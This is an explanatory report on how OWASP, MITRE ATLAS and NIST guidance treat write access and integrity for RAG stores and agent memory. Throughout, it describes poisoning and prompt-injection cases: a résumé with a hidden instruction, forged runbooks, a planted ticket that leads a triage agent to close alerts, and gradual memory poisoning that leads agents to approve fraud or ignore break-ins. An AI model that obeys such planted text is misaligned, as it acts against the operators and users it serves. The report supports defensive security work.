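# How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST guidance treat write access and integrity for AI retrieval stores and agent memory

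## What does protecting writes to retrieval stores and agent memory involve?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the question. Organisations use RAG so that a general-purpose model can answer from their own policies, case files or manuals without being retrained. In an AI agent, a language model calls tools and works through a task in several steps. Many agents also have a memory, which is information they save and read back in later sessions.

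In both designs, text that one person stores shapes the answers someone else gets later. Anyone who can write to the store can therefore influence those answers without changing the model or the conversation. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for placing false or malicious content in a store or memory so that the system later acts on it. Write integrity is the assurance that entries were added and changed only in authorised ways.

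Three organisations publish guidance relevant to write integrity. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community of security practitioners, MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### One document, from wiki to answer

Suppose a company's security team runs a RAG assistant over its runbooks, the instructions analysts follow when a given alert fires. The runbook for stolen passwords starts out in the company wiki. Anyone with edit rights there can change it, so the wiki is the first point at which someone can write to the assistant's store.

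The next step is ingestion, in which a connector, a program with its own account, copies new and changed pages, extracts their text and attaches labels such as the owner and the confidentiality class. Extraction is a second write point because it can pick up words that human readers of the page would not see, such as white letters on a white background. Anyone who can change the connector's settings can also add a new source.

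Software then splits the page into passages, or chunks, which *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes as semantic units of a size the model can process. The chunks carry labels, and a person who can change these can pass off a draft as an approved procedure without altering its text. Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An altered vector can make its passage turn up for unrelated questions. Chunks and vectors go into the retrieval store, where any account with sufficient database rights can insert, overwrite or delete entries, or replace the whole index.

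When an analyst asks about a stolen password, the software embeds the question and fetches the *k* closest chunks. A second model, called a reranker, often reorders them by relevance. The search adds nothing to the store, but it determines which earlier writes reach the model. In the threat model of *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered RAG defences, an attacker who gets more than *k*/2 matching documents into the results supplies most of what the model reads, so three are enough if the system fetches five.

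Finally, the software puts the passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. The model cannot reliably distinguish reference material from instructions in that prompt. If the analyst copies the answer into a ticket and the assistant also indexes tickets, the answer becomes a source that can be retrieved for later prompts.

The write path is the whole route from the original source to the stored entry. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works on RAG security by the stage at which each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 works that mainly present attacks, 42 poison the knowledge before any search takes place. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, only 4 act at that stage, by protecting the integrity and provenance of the knowledge base. Paper counts cannot show which defences work best, and the researchers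 made the final selection by hand, but the gap is large enough that a defender looking for tested write controls has little research to draw on.

The timing of checks also matters, because many stores take in new documents continuously while users query them. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) deals with such stores, so it counts an attack as successful if a search returns the poisoned item for the targeted question before the defender contains it. If checks run only overnight, searches can return a poisoned item for up to a day before the next check.

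### One memory, from ticket to recall

Writes reach agent memory by a shorter route than they reach retrieval stores, and fewer people watch it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts as long as the session, from long-term memory, which the agent keeps in a persistent store. Long-term memory can hold facts, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent loads and follows. Procedures are the most attractive target because they directly govern what the agent does.

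Say the security team's assistant is now an agent that triages alerts. It reads in a ticket that a certain machine is the company's approved vulnerability scanner and that alerts about it need no follow-up. The agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, tells it to save relevant information, so it judges the line relevant and writes it to memory. Three weeks later, an alert about that machine arrives, and the agent finds the entry in its memory and closes the alert. If an intruder wrote the ticket, nothing in the later session shows that.

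The decision to save can come about in four ways, which Dash and colleagues call write channels:

- An explicit instruction in something the agent reads tells it to remember a particular statement, and the agent stores it as given.
- A standing policy in the system prompt asks the agent to keep useful information, and the model judges what qualifies. The scanner entry arrived like this.
- The session grows too long or ends, and the agent condenses its history into lasting notes. An outsider can pad a document so that this happens while the malicious text is in view.
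- The agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a reusable procedure.

In the last three, the model determines what goes into memory. Dash and colleagues describe the write as a function from the agent's context to the store, and that context mixes the user's words with web pages, tool results and older memories. They found that there is typically no validation step between the model's decision to save something and its storage. Their detailed examples come from two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, so the finding may not apply to every product.

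Entries also change after the first write, when the system merges or summarises them, and these changes can distort an entry without any attacker. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a summariser authorised to edit a record can still turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. They review an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

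### Read control and write control

Read control governs who may see an entry, and write control governs who may create, change or delete one. Practitioners have mostly worried about reading. Carlay (2026), in *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, recalls that in almost every conversation about RAG over two years, someone nervously asked how to stop the database from sending the model more than the user is allowed to see. Carlay first recommends row-level security, in which the database checks who is asking and drops every chunk that person may not read, however well it matches the query. Carlay adds that restricting who can insert, update, classify or relabel chunks is just as important.

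Restricting who can read a retrieval store does not make up for weak control over what gets written to it. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its 2025 list of LLM risks, describes an applicant who hides a sentence in a résumé telling the model to recommend the candidate. Suppose only the recruiters for that vacancy can read its applications. When one of them asks about the candidate, the database confirms that the recruiter may see the file, and the hidden sentence goes to the model with the rest of the résumé. The instruction reaches the model even though every read rule worked as designed and the applicant never had permission to read anything in the store.

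The read rules limit the damage because the sentence cannot reach anyone hiring for another post. They cannot keep it from the recruiters on this vacancy, who are allowed to read it.

A well-made set of controls separates permission to query documents from permission to change the index. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) has one control for vector stores that applies document-level permissions to every kind of query, and another that allows only privileged identities to create, delete, replace or redirect an index. The second control protects the index as a whole, but it doesn't stop a connector that is allowed to add documents from adding bad ones.

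### Effective writers

The applicant for write access is an effective writer, meaning anyone whose text can end up in the store, with or without an account on it. A defender has to find these writers by starting from the store's sources. The database's account list is little help because it may show only three connectors and an administrator.

The list of who can actually write to a store can be long. Suppose the security team's assistant now indexes tickets, logs and threat feeds alongside the runbooks. Anyone who can email the helpdesk can open a ticket. An intruder can write to the logs by trying to sign in with any username they choose, or by sending a web request with a made-up browser name, since servers commonly record both. A threat feed carries whatever its contributors submit, and some feeds accept contributions from the public. If the assistant files its own incident summaries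 as tickets, it can also write to the store, and so can everyone whose text it summarised.

This matches the threat model in *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which concerns a system that diagnoses faults in server clusters. The attacker never touches the machine that runs the model. Instead, they edit a runbook repository or a wiki with many editors, or get text into a pipeline that indexes tickets and reviews of past incidents. The harm occurs when an engineer runs a destructive command that the assistant recommended. Dash and colleagues assume an equally weak attacker for agent memory, one who cannot read or modify the memory directly, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model is running. This attacker can only plant text in a web page, document, email or tool result.

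A retrieval library such as FAISS, which many systems use for vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, and leaves that to the system around it, as *TriShieldRAG* notes. Carlay describes how the identities of many users are replaced by one service account when an application queries a database. The same loss can happen on writes, when an ingestion connector loads documents from thousands of authors and the store records the connector as the only writer.

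### The six write controls

The measures that protect a write path fall into six groups.

1. Writer authorisation settles which people, programs and agents may create, change or delete entries. For example, runbook owners may publish to the runbook index, and the connector that imports tickets may not.
2. Source authentication and provenance confirm that content comes from where it appears to come from, and keep a record of its origin, its writer and its later changes. In the scheme of *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), each memory gets a label (user, trusted tool, agent or untrusted external source) according to the channel it arrived on. A web page that claims to speak for the user still gets the last of these labels.
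3. Content checks before storage inspect new material and reject it or hold it for review. *TriFleetRCA* places a guard in front of the runbook store to catch documents that carry instructions to the model rather than information, a hard line to draw when every runbook consists of instructions.
4. Separation keeps tenants, meaning the customers or departments that share a system, out of each other's entries, and keeps what agents write apart from what people write. A firm that monitors security for several clients would give each its own partition and store the assistant's summaries where a search can leave them out.
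5. Tamper protection and logging of writes make unauthorised changes to stored entries difficult or at least visible, and record who wrote what and when. If the system computes a digital fingerprint of every chunk at ingestion, a later comparison exposes a chunk that an administrator has edited directly in the database.
6. Expiry, versioning and rollback remove entries that have served their time, preserve earlier versions and allow a return to the state before a bad write. The note about the approved scanner could lapse after 90 days unless someone renews it. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging agent memory that is no longer needed, and FINOS requires a vector store to log and verify any rollback.

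Strictly, the first two controls are one condition. Lin and colleagues define write authorisation as a property of the whole memory. Every entry must have a known source, and an authenticated check must have allowed that source to make that particular write at the time. A single entry of unknown origin means the whole memory fails the condition. Their definition of rollback requires the restored state to respect deletions and access changes made since that state was saved. Otherwise, the repair brings back records that somebody had lawfully erased. Deleting a bad record may also not be enough, because summaries and index entries derived from it can remain.

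These protections have drawbacks. Filters reject some legitimate material. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, favours delaying each write until its authority and provenance are established, but acknowledges that keeping the evidence takes storage and time that no benchmark yet measures.

An authenticated writer can still write something false. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* cites a test with numerical claims in which attacks by an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often with provenance checks as with no defence.

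### Kinds of guidance

OWASP, MITRE and NIST have published several kinds of document that touch on these controls, and each kind has a different job.

OWASP (2026) released its current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The ranked list is written for developers, architects, security teams and heads of information security, and pairs each risk with attack scenarios and mitigations. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) says it tested expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists vector and embedding weaknesses, the category closest to retrieval stores, ninth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates OWASP's separate Top 10 for agentic applications to December 2025.

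A threat taxonomy sorts attacks into classes and gives them agreed names, so that researchers, engineers and standards writers mean the same thing by "poisoning". NIST publishes one, titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It also covers mitigations, but it doesn't set requirements that an organization could comply with.

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. It contains numbered attack techniques and case studies. Security analysts and red teams (who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses) use it to plan tests and label what they observe. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are numbered defences that MITRE can link to the techniques they counter.

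NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the main American control catalogue, a list of safeguards that organisations can select and put in place. It covers information systems in general and is meant primarily for federal agencies, though many other organisations use it. NIST adapts it to a particular kind of system through a control overlay, a tailored selection from the catalogue. Carlay, drawing on work with public agencies, argues that the database safeguards auditors already expect under 800-53 also apply to RAG.

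OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, now at version 1.0, is written for developers, architects, security engineers and auditors. It has 191 requirements that an assessor can check, at three levels of assurance, and one of its twelve chapters covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. The standard leaves governance to other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks across an organisation.

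Different kinds of guidance can state the same concern very differently. The 2025 risk list includes the advice to "accept data only from trusted and verified sources" but does not explain how to verify them. A typical AISVS requirement, such as one about agents' credentials, begins "Verify that" and then states something an auditor can mark as done or not done. A document's treatment of a control can be scored 0 if the document does not mention it, 1 if it states only a goal, 2 if it names a mechanism and 3 if it sets a requirement with a pass or fail result. Recommendations with higher scores are easier to audit, but the score does not show whether they would stop the attacks that researchers have measured.

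## What does the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications say about writing to retrieval stores?

The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has one entry on retrieval stores (LLM08:2025, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses), and most of that entry's advice concerns reading from them. It addresses writing directly in one of its five risks, one of its three attack scenarios and one of its four measures. A separate entry on data and model poisoning covers some of what it leaves out, but that advice is mostly about training data. The 2026 edition covers poisoned retrieval data more broadly, across several entries.

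### Risks and scenarios in LLM08:2025

Unauthorised access, leaks between tenants and embedding inversion can all expose information. In embedding inversion, an attacker reconstructs much of the original text from a stored vector. OWASP also lists a change in the model's manner as a risk. In its example, a model without retrieval might respond kindly to a person overwhelmed by student debt, while the same model with retrieval might just recommend paying quickly and spending less. The example involves no attack, but it shows that legitimate documents also change how a model behaves.

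Poisoning is the only risk listed that is clearly about writing to the store. OWASP says it can come from insiders, prompts, data seeding or unverified data providers, and that it can be unintentional. These sources include employees with legitimate edit rights and users whose prompts the system stores. OWASP doesn't define data seeding, which probably refers to the first bulk load of documents into a new store.

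Alongside the risk of leaks between tenants, OWASP warns of "federation knowledge conflict", in which documents from several sources contradict each other. OWASP treats this as an error in combining data, but an attacker with write access can cause the same conflict on purpose. If an intruder adds a second runbook for handling stolen passwords to the security team's store, a search may return both versions, and the model has no dependable way to tell which one is genuine.

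Among the attack scenarios, only the résumé with the hidden sentence involves a write. OWASP recommends extracting text with tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content, and validating every document before it enters the knowledge base. This is the most specific write control in the entry. An extractor that ignores formatting turns white letters into ordinary text, so a filter or a reviewer can detect the hidden sentence. It doesn't stop an instruction the applicant wrote in visible text, or a claim to a degree the applicant never earned. Catching those depends on validation, and OWASP doesn't specify which checks a document must pass.

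### Which measures govern writing

OWASP recommends four measures in LLM08:2025. The table sorts them by their stated purpose.

| Measure | What OWASP recommends | Reading or writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and access control | Fine-grained permissions and strict partitions between user groups | Reading, on the stated purpose |
| Data validation and source authentication | Validation pipelines, regular integrity audits, trusted sources only | Writing |
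| Data review for combination and classification | Review of merged datasets, and tags that set access levels | Happens at the time of writing, mainly to control reading |
| Monitoring and logging | Immutable logs of retrieval activities | Reading |

The access-control measure is the most open to interpretation. Its partitions exist "to prevent unauthorized access between different classes of users", and access could include writing. But the matching scenario is about one group's embeddings appearing in answers to another group, and the remedy is a database that lets groups reach only their own information. A partition blocks writes from one group to another if the database enforces it on inserts. If the application only filters searches by partition, an attacker who can set a record's tenant label can place the record in another group's partition. Partitions also offer no protection within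 a group, and everyone who can edit the runbook wiki may well belong to the same department.

Of OWASP's mitigations, data validation and source authentication addresses writes most directly. It calls for a validation pipeline before storage and audits afterwards, so a defender has two chances to catch a bad document. OWASP says to audit "regularly" without giving an interval, and to look for "hidden codes" without defining them. Its scenario of a résumé containing hidden text is the closest thing to an example.

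The rule about accepting data only from trusted sources is also hard to apply to the résumé, because a recruiter has to take files from strangers. A helpdesk mailbox has the same problem. The rule suits vendor manuals, internal policies and other material with few, known authors. For an open inbox, the defender has to rely on content checks and on limiting what the stored text can influence.

OWASP recommends reviewing a dataset after combining sources and tagging its contents to control access levels. Tags are attached as the data goes in, so tagging is part of the write path even though it controls who can read the data. Anyone who can change a tag can show a restricted document to more people, or hide a correct runbook from the analysts who need it. OWASP doesn't say who may set or change tags. Carlay's advice to restrict relabelling as tightly as inserting addresses this gap.

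The logging measure is the clearest case of a read control where a defender would also want a write control. Suppose an attacker replaces the runbook for stolen passwords on Monday, and an analyst follows it on Thursday. A retrieval log records the analyst's question, the analyst's account and the chunk that the search returned, so an investigator can find everyone else who received the same chunk. The log doesn't record which account inserted the chunk, when, or what text it replaced. If the log keeps only the chunk's identifier and the attacker overwrote the text under the old identifier, the investigator can't tell from the log that the text changed. The measure's "immutable" requirement applies only to the log, so it doesn't prevent changes to the store.

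LLM08:2025 doesn't specify who may insert, change or delete entries. It gives no advice on keeping versions, letting entries expire or rolling back a bad write, and it doesn't recommend keeping an assistant's own output separate from documents that people wrote.

### The 2025 entry on poisoning

Some of the missing controls appear four places higher on the 2025 list, in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. The entry defines poisoning as manipulating the data used for pre-training (a model's first, general stage of training), fine-tuning (adapting it to a task) or embedding. Embedding is the step that fills a retrieval store, so a poisoned runbook fits the definition. The rest of the entry is mostly about training. For instance, one of its ten measures is to monitor training loss, which tracks a model's errors as it learns. This doesn't apply to a retrieval store, because adding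 a document doesn't involve any training.

Two of OWASP's recommendations would also work well for a runbook index. The first is to track where data came from and how it changed, using CycloneDX, OWASP's own format for inventories of software components, or an ML-BOM, the equivalent inventory for machine learning. The second is data version control, which records changes to a dataset and so helps to expose manipulation. Together they would give the index the provenance and versions that LLM08:2025 leaves out.

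Both measures, the inventory and the snapshots, need adapting. An inventory that lists "wiki export" as a single dataset cannot identify the page an attacker edited. Monthly snapshots will miss a runbook that somebody altered and restored between snapshots. A team that consults only the retrieval entry won't find either measure.

OWASP also names weak restrictions on resources as a cause of poisoning, since they may let in unsafe data. The closest measure it recommends is to use infrastructure controls that keep the model from accessing unintended data sources. These controls do not restrict who may write to the sources the model is supposed to use.

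Two of the ten measures instead add a write path. OWASP advises storing user-supplied information in a vector database, "allowing adjustments without re-training the entire model", and elsewhere recommends RAG to reduce hallucinations (fluent but false statements). There is a good reason to keep user data out of training: a company can delete a bad record from a database, but it has no comparably simple way to remove what a model learned from that record. But once the database holds user-supplied information, every user can in effect write to it. OWASP doesn't attach a write control to either recommendation, so a developer who follows them needs to get the validation advice from LLM08:2025.

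### What changed in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition renumbers some risks, which affects existing control lists. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved from LLM08 to LLM09, and LLM08 is now Hidden Context Exposure. Data and Model Poisoning moved from LLM04 to LLM05. A supplier questionnaire that requires "LLM08 controls" without a year now refers to a different risk.

Two software vendors disagree on whether the scope of the vector entry changed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published two days after the list, describes it as "scope unchanged". According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the entry covers any system in which similarity search decides what the model sees, including RAG, agent memory held as vectors, semantic caches and deduplication pipelines. LLM08:2025 mentions only systems that use RAG, so if Respan paraphrases OWASP accurately, the scope grew. Invicti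 may mean that the kinds of weakness are the same, even if the entry now covers more systems.

The additions matter for write integrity because each has its own way of taking in text:

- A semantic cache stores earlier answers and reuses one when a new question is close enough in meaning. Ordinary use fills it, so an answer that an attacker managed to distort could go to the next person who asks something similar.
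- A deduplication pipeline drops items that look nearly identical. An attacker who gets a slightly altered runbook in first might cause the pipeline to discard the genuine one as a duplicate.
- Vector-backed agent memory takes in whatever the agent saves. An agent that keeps its notes in a plain file and loads the whole file each time uses no similarity search, so on Respan's description its memory would fall outside the entry.

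Neither vendor describes the measures in LLM09:2026. Respan says effective controls for these weaknesses sit at the retrieval layer rather than in the prompt. Its examples are embedding inversion, retrieval across tenants and access controls that ignore permissions, which all involve reading from the store, not writing to it. Defenders should check whether OWASP now also recommends logging writes in LLM09:2026 before citing the entry as support for a write control.

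The change to the poisoning entry is clearer. Respan reports that LLM05:2026 covers poisoning wherever a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and that it names retrieval augmentation alongside pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding creation and model distribution. The 2025 definition went no further than embedding data. Respan also notes that poisoning is difficult to catch because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so it passes routine tests. A poisoned retrieval entry is similar in that it affects only the questions that retrieve it.

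Prompt injection, still first on the list, now also covers part of this subject. Invicti points out that an injection that reaches persistent memory or a RAG corpus affects every later interaction that reads from that store. Respan also lists persistent memory and retrieved content among the routes for injection.

A write attack can therefore fall under any of three entries. Respan distinguishes them by mechanism. Prompt injection works because the model follows instructions, whereas vector weaknesses exploit the geometry of the embedding space and often need no instructions at all. Applied to the security team's runbook index, that division would look roughly like this:

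| What the attacker plants | Most natural 2026 entry |
|---|---|
| A runbook with a concealed order to the model | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| A runbook with a false procedure and no order to the model | LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning |
| A passage tuned so that its vector lies close to many unrelated questions | LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

The résumé would belong in the top row, although OWASP's 2025 edition lists it under vector and embedding weaknesses and calls it data poisoning. The distinction makes little difference to the person who runs the index when a document is written to it. All three documents arrive through the same connector and raise the same questions about who sent them, who checked them and how to remove them. An organisation that assigns each numbered risk to a different owner could end up with nobody in charge of the connector.

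In the 2026 edition, OWASP limits the LLM list to models that are components of an application. Once a model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and set off consequences elsewhere, OWASP's separate list for agentic applications applies, and that list has its own entry for memory poisoning, ASI06. The triage agent that saved the note about the approved scanner falls under the agentic list. Its memory could still come under LLM09:2026 if it consists of vectors, and Respan and Invicti both report that OWASP advises reading the two lists together.

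The 2026 edition also makes such comparisons easier. According to Invicti, OWASP replaced the framework links in every 2025 entry with one appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the agentic list, and specifies which version of each it uses. Because the mapping is at the level of risks, it can lead a reader from LLM09:2026 to related material in other frameworks, but a link between two entries doesn't establish that they recommend the same control.

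### Retrieved text in Hidden Context Exposure

LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, replaces the 2025 entry on system prompt leaks. It covers material that an application puts in the model's context window without showing it to the user. Respan describes the risk as someone extracting, inferring or reconstructing this material without authorisation.

Accounts differ on how much retrieved text this includes. Respan and Invicti both mention retrieved policy text from RAG systems and configuration stores. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security-training company SecureFlag, lists "retrieved policy or knowledge-base text", which would include ordinary manuals as well as rules the model must apply. Invicti also includes any other material in the context window that the user cannot see, which would cover nearly every passage a search returns. None of the three mentions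 agent memory, though Invicti's wording would include recalled memories too.

All three accounts describe the text as something that may leak. The entry is about confidentiality and has no rule for who may write a policy document or how to detect a forged one. Invicti quotes OWASP's central advice, which is to assume that hidden context "is discoverable" and to keep secrets out of it. It also reports that severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the leaked text.

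A leak can still help an attacker write. Invicti explains that disclosed behavioural logic makes prompt injection more targeted, and the same should hold for planted documents. An outsider who learns the heading phrasing and labels used in the company's runbooks can imitate both, and similarity search will rank the imitation higher. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the agent's memory, and a leak of this kind would remove part of that limitation.

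### What the 2026 ranking measures

Every earlier edition ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It classified 6,639 of them, about 86%; the rest lacked enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Respan reports that the project gave the incidents a low weight so that one year of imperfect data could not overturn the community's judgement.

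Suppose, for illustration, that votes and incidents each gave a risk a score from 0 to 10, with votes weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%. A risk that scored 9 on votes and 1 on incidents would total 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. A risk that scored 2 on votes and 9 on incidents would total 3.75, nearly double its vote score but still far behind the first risk.

Prompt injection kept first place on the list, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Excessive Agency, the risk that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, ranked high in both and rose from sixth to third.

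OWASP's project leads attribute the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": teams work so hard against it that few clean cases reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. The counts alone can't establish that, because they would also be low if victims did not notice or report the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes only that practitioners rank the risk first although the record contains relatively few incidents.

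Under-reporting is a particular concern for attacks on a store's contents. Vulnerability databases catalogue flaws in products, and if somebody changes a page in a company's wiki and the company's assistant repeats it, there is no product flaw for a researcher to report. The company may never learn of the change either, especially if it followed LLM08:2025 exactly and logged only retrievals. If the false answer later causes harm that reaches a public record, whoever classifies the case might reasonably call it misinformation, since the visible event is a model giving a wrong answer.

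Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved from eighth to ninth, but this is very weak evidence that the risk is now considered less serious. Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Hidden Context Exposure and the vector entry each dropped one place and kept their relative order. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose past some or all of them, while Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to last.

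More fundamentally, the ranking has no category for write attacks. The three planted runbooks would count towards first, fifth and ninth place respectively, and ninth place also includes embedding inversion and leaks between tenants. The list therefore doesn't show how frequent or severe attacks on the write path are, and the ninth place for vectors doesn't justify a security team's decision to put off protecting its index.

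The reasoning behind the new order does affect how much weight write controls get. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, urges developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. This is sound advice for an agent with tools, because a poisoned entry can do less damage if the agent lacks permission to act on it. It gives less protection to an assistant that only answers questions. In the threat model of *TriFleetRCA*, an engineer reads a destructive command in a forged runbook and types it in personally, so the assistant never exceeds its permissions. The remaining safeguards are the engineer's judgement and any controls that keep forged runbooks out of the store.

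## What does OWASP's guidance on AI agents say about writing to memory?

OWASP covers agent memory in two documents, both dated December 2025. *Agentic AI* (OWASP, 2025), now at version 1.1, numbers the threats to agents from T1 to T17 and groups countermeasures into playbooks. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), published on 9 December, lists Memory and Context Poisoning as its sixth risk, ASI06. Both documents ask for much more control over writes than the 2025 LLM list does, including checks before an agent saves something and a way to undo a bad write. Neither defines a trusted source or explicitly requires a person to approve a memory before the agent stores it.

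OWASP's page for the agentic list still showed the December edition on 18 August 2026, two weeks after the new LLM list came out. The threat guide still uses the 2025 numbers for the LLM risks.

### Memory poisoning in the threat guide

OWASP defines memory poisoning (T1) as exploiting an agent's short-term or long-term memory to introduce malicious or false data. Attacks on short-term memory exploit the agent's limited context so that it repeats a sensitive operation or loads manipulated data. Attacks on long-term memory plant false information that later sessions read. OWASP lists corrupted knowledge bases, exposed data and higher privileges for the attacker among the results.

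Memory is shared if more than one user or agent can read an entry, however long the entry lasts. If each user's memory is isolated, OWASP expects the attacker to poison it through direct prompt injection, meaning instructions typed into the conversation. If users share a memory, one user can affect the others. In OWASP's example, an attacker inserts a wrong refund policy into the shared memory of a customer service system, and other agents apply it.

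Isolation protects less than this contrast suggests. In OWASP's threat model for an office copilot, an attacker without an account on the copilot can poison its memory through indirect prompt injection, by putting instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email. The poisoned memory then leaks data every time the user talks to the copilot.

Several of OWASP's scenarios describe gradual attacks. An attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent until it registers chartered flights as free. Another submits slightly altered fraudulent expense claims, which the agent flags at first and later approves as normal. A third feeds false sensor readings to a home security agent until it ignores break-ins. In the last two cases, the input arrives through a channel the system has to accept, so verifying the source would not stop the attack. Checking entries one at a time could also miss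 it, because no single entry looks far from normal.

In one scenario listed under T1, the attacker spreads an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, so the agent never has enough history in view to recognise it. This attack involves no false entry. OWASP recommends session isolation against memory poisoning, but isolation could make this attack easier by removing the history that might expose it.

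OWASP distinguishes T1 from related threats by the kind of data involved. The 2025 LLM entry on poisoning covers static data, while T1 covers memory that changes as the agent runs. T12 covers messages between agents, and T17 covers compromised models, libraries and tools. OWASP covers the poisoning of RAG sources in the LLM list. So if the triage agent keeps its notes in the same vector database as the runbooks, a defender has to consult the threat guide for the notes and the LLM list for the runbooks.

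### What the memory playbook asks for

Playbook 2 covers memory poisoning together with cascading hallucinations (T5), in which an agent's false statement enters memory or passes to other agents and grows from there. This is why the playbook includes checks on whether a memory is true as well as on where it came from. Its proactive step has eight measures:

- Scan candidate entries for anomalies, let only "trusted sources" create persistent memories, and apply cryptographic validation to long-term data.
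- Log access to memory.
- Isolate sessions from each other.
- Let the agent retrieve only memories relevant to its current task.
- Limit how long the agent keeps data, depending on sensitivity.
- Require a source for every memory update.
- Require "multi-agent and external validation" before saving a change that persists across sessions.
- Check new knowledge against trusted sources before long-term storage, using what OWASP calls probabilistic truth-checking.

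The reactive step, which covers memories already stored, calls for detecting unexpected updates in the memory logs and flagging memory that changes unusually often. The defender should then revalidate suspect entries, recheck older knowledge for drift and, if something is wrong, use "AI-generated memory snapshots" to restore an earlier validated state.

In the detective step, OWASP tells defenders to compare new knowledge with established facts and to keep low-trust inputs out of decisions. It also tells them to record how knowledge has changed, keep versions of it, analyse access patterns over time, and check that the logs are intact.

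Validating a memory before saving it would add the step that Dash and colleagues found missing between an agent deciding to remember something and storing it. OWASP doesn't say what the other agents should check, or whether they should run a different model. A second copy of the same model may well find the ticket's claim about the approved scanner as plausible as the first copy did. Checking the claim against the company's asset inventory would be a better test, and "external validation" could mean that.

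Truth-checking has a similar limit. An inventory can show whether a scanner is approved, but there is often nothing to check a user's stated preference against.

A snapshot also copies any poisoned entry that nobody has noticed. If the scanner note sat in memory for three weeks, the team would have to know when it arrived to choose a clean snapshot, and restoring it would discard three weeks of legitimate notes. Source attribution would help more here, because the team could find and remove everything that came from the same ticket.

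The playbook gives the least detail on who is authorised to write to memory. In its summary of T1, OWASP calls for "robust authentication mechanisms for memory access", but Playbook 2 has no matching measure. Its access policies limit what the agent may retrieve. In Playbook 3, on tools and supply chains, OWASP does call for peer review of "memory definitions", but it doesn't explain the term, which probably refers to how a memory is set up and not to the entries in it.

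### The nine guidelines in ASI06

ASI06 builds on T1. An early OWASP draft quoted the T1 definition, but the text changed before publication, and OWASP (2025) credits reviewers in its launch post with making the public draft deeper and more unified. The published entry is broader than T1. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, it covers the poisoning of RAG stores and context windows as well as memory.

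In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the developer Will Velida quotes nine prevention guidelines from the entry and compares each with Biotrackr, a health-data assistant he built. The table sorts the guidelines under the six write controls, using OWASP's wording as Velida quotes it.

| Guideline | What OWASP asks for | Write control |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline protection | Encryption and "least-privilege access" | Writer authorisation, in part |
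| Content validation | "Scan all new memory writes" and model outputs "before commit" | Content checks before storage |
| Segmentation | "Isolate user sessions and domain contexts" | Separation |
| Access and retention | Allow "only authenticated, curated sources"; limit access by task and retention by sensitivity | Source authentication; expiry |
| Provenance and anomalies | "Require source attribution"; detect suspicious updates or frequencies | Provenance; logging of writes |
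| Self-reinforcing memory | Prevent "automatic re-ingestion" of the agent's own outputs into "trusted memory" | Separation of agent-written entries |
| Resilience | Adversarial tests, snapshots, rollback and version control; human review "for high-risk actions"; namespaces, trust scores, expiry and quarantine in shared stores | Versioning and rollback; separation; expiry |
| Expiry | "Expire unverified memory" | Expiry |
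| Weighted retrieval | Require "two factors to surface high-impact memory"; let low-trust entries decay | Mainly a read control, based on provenance |

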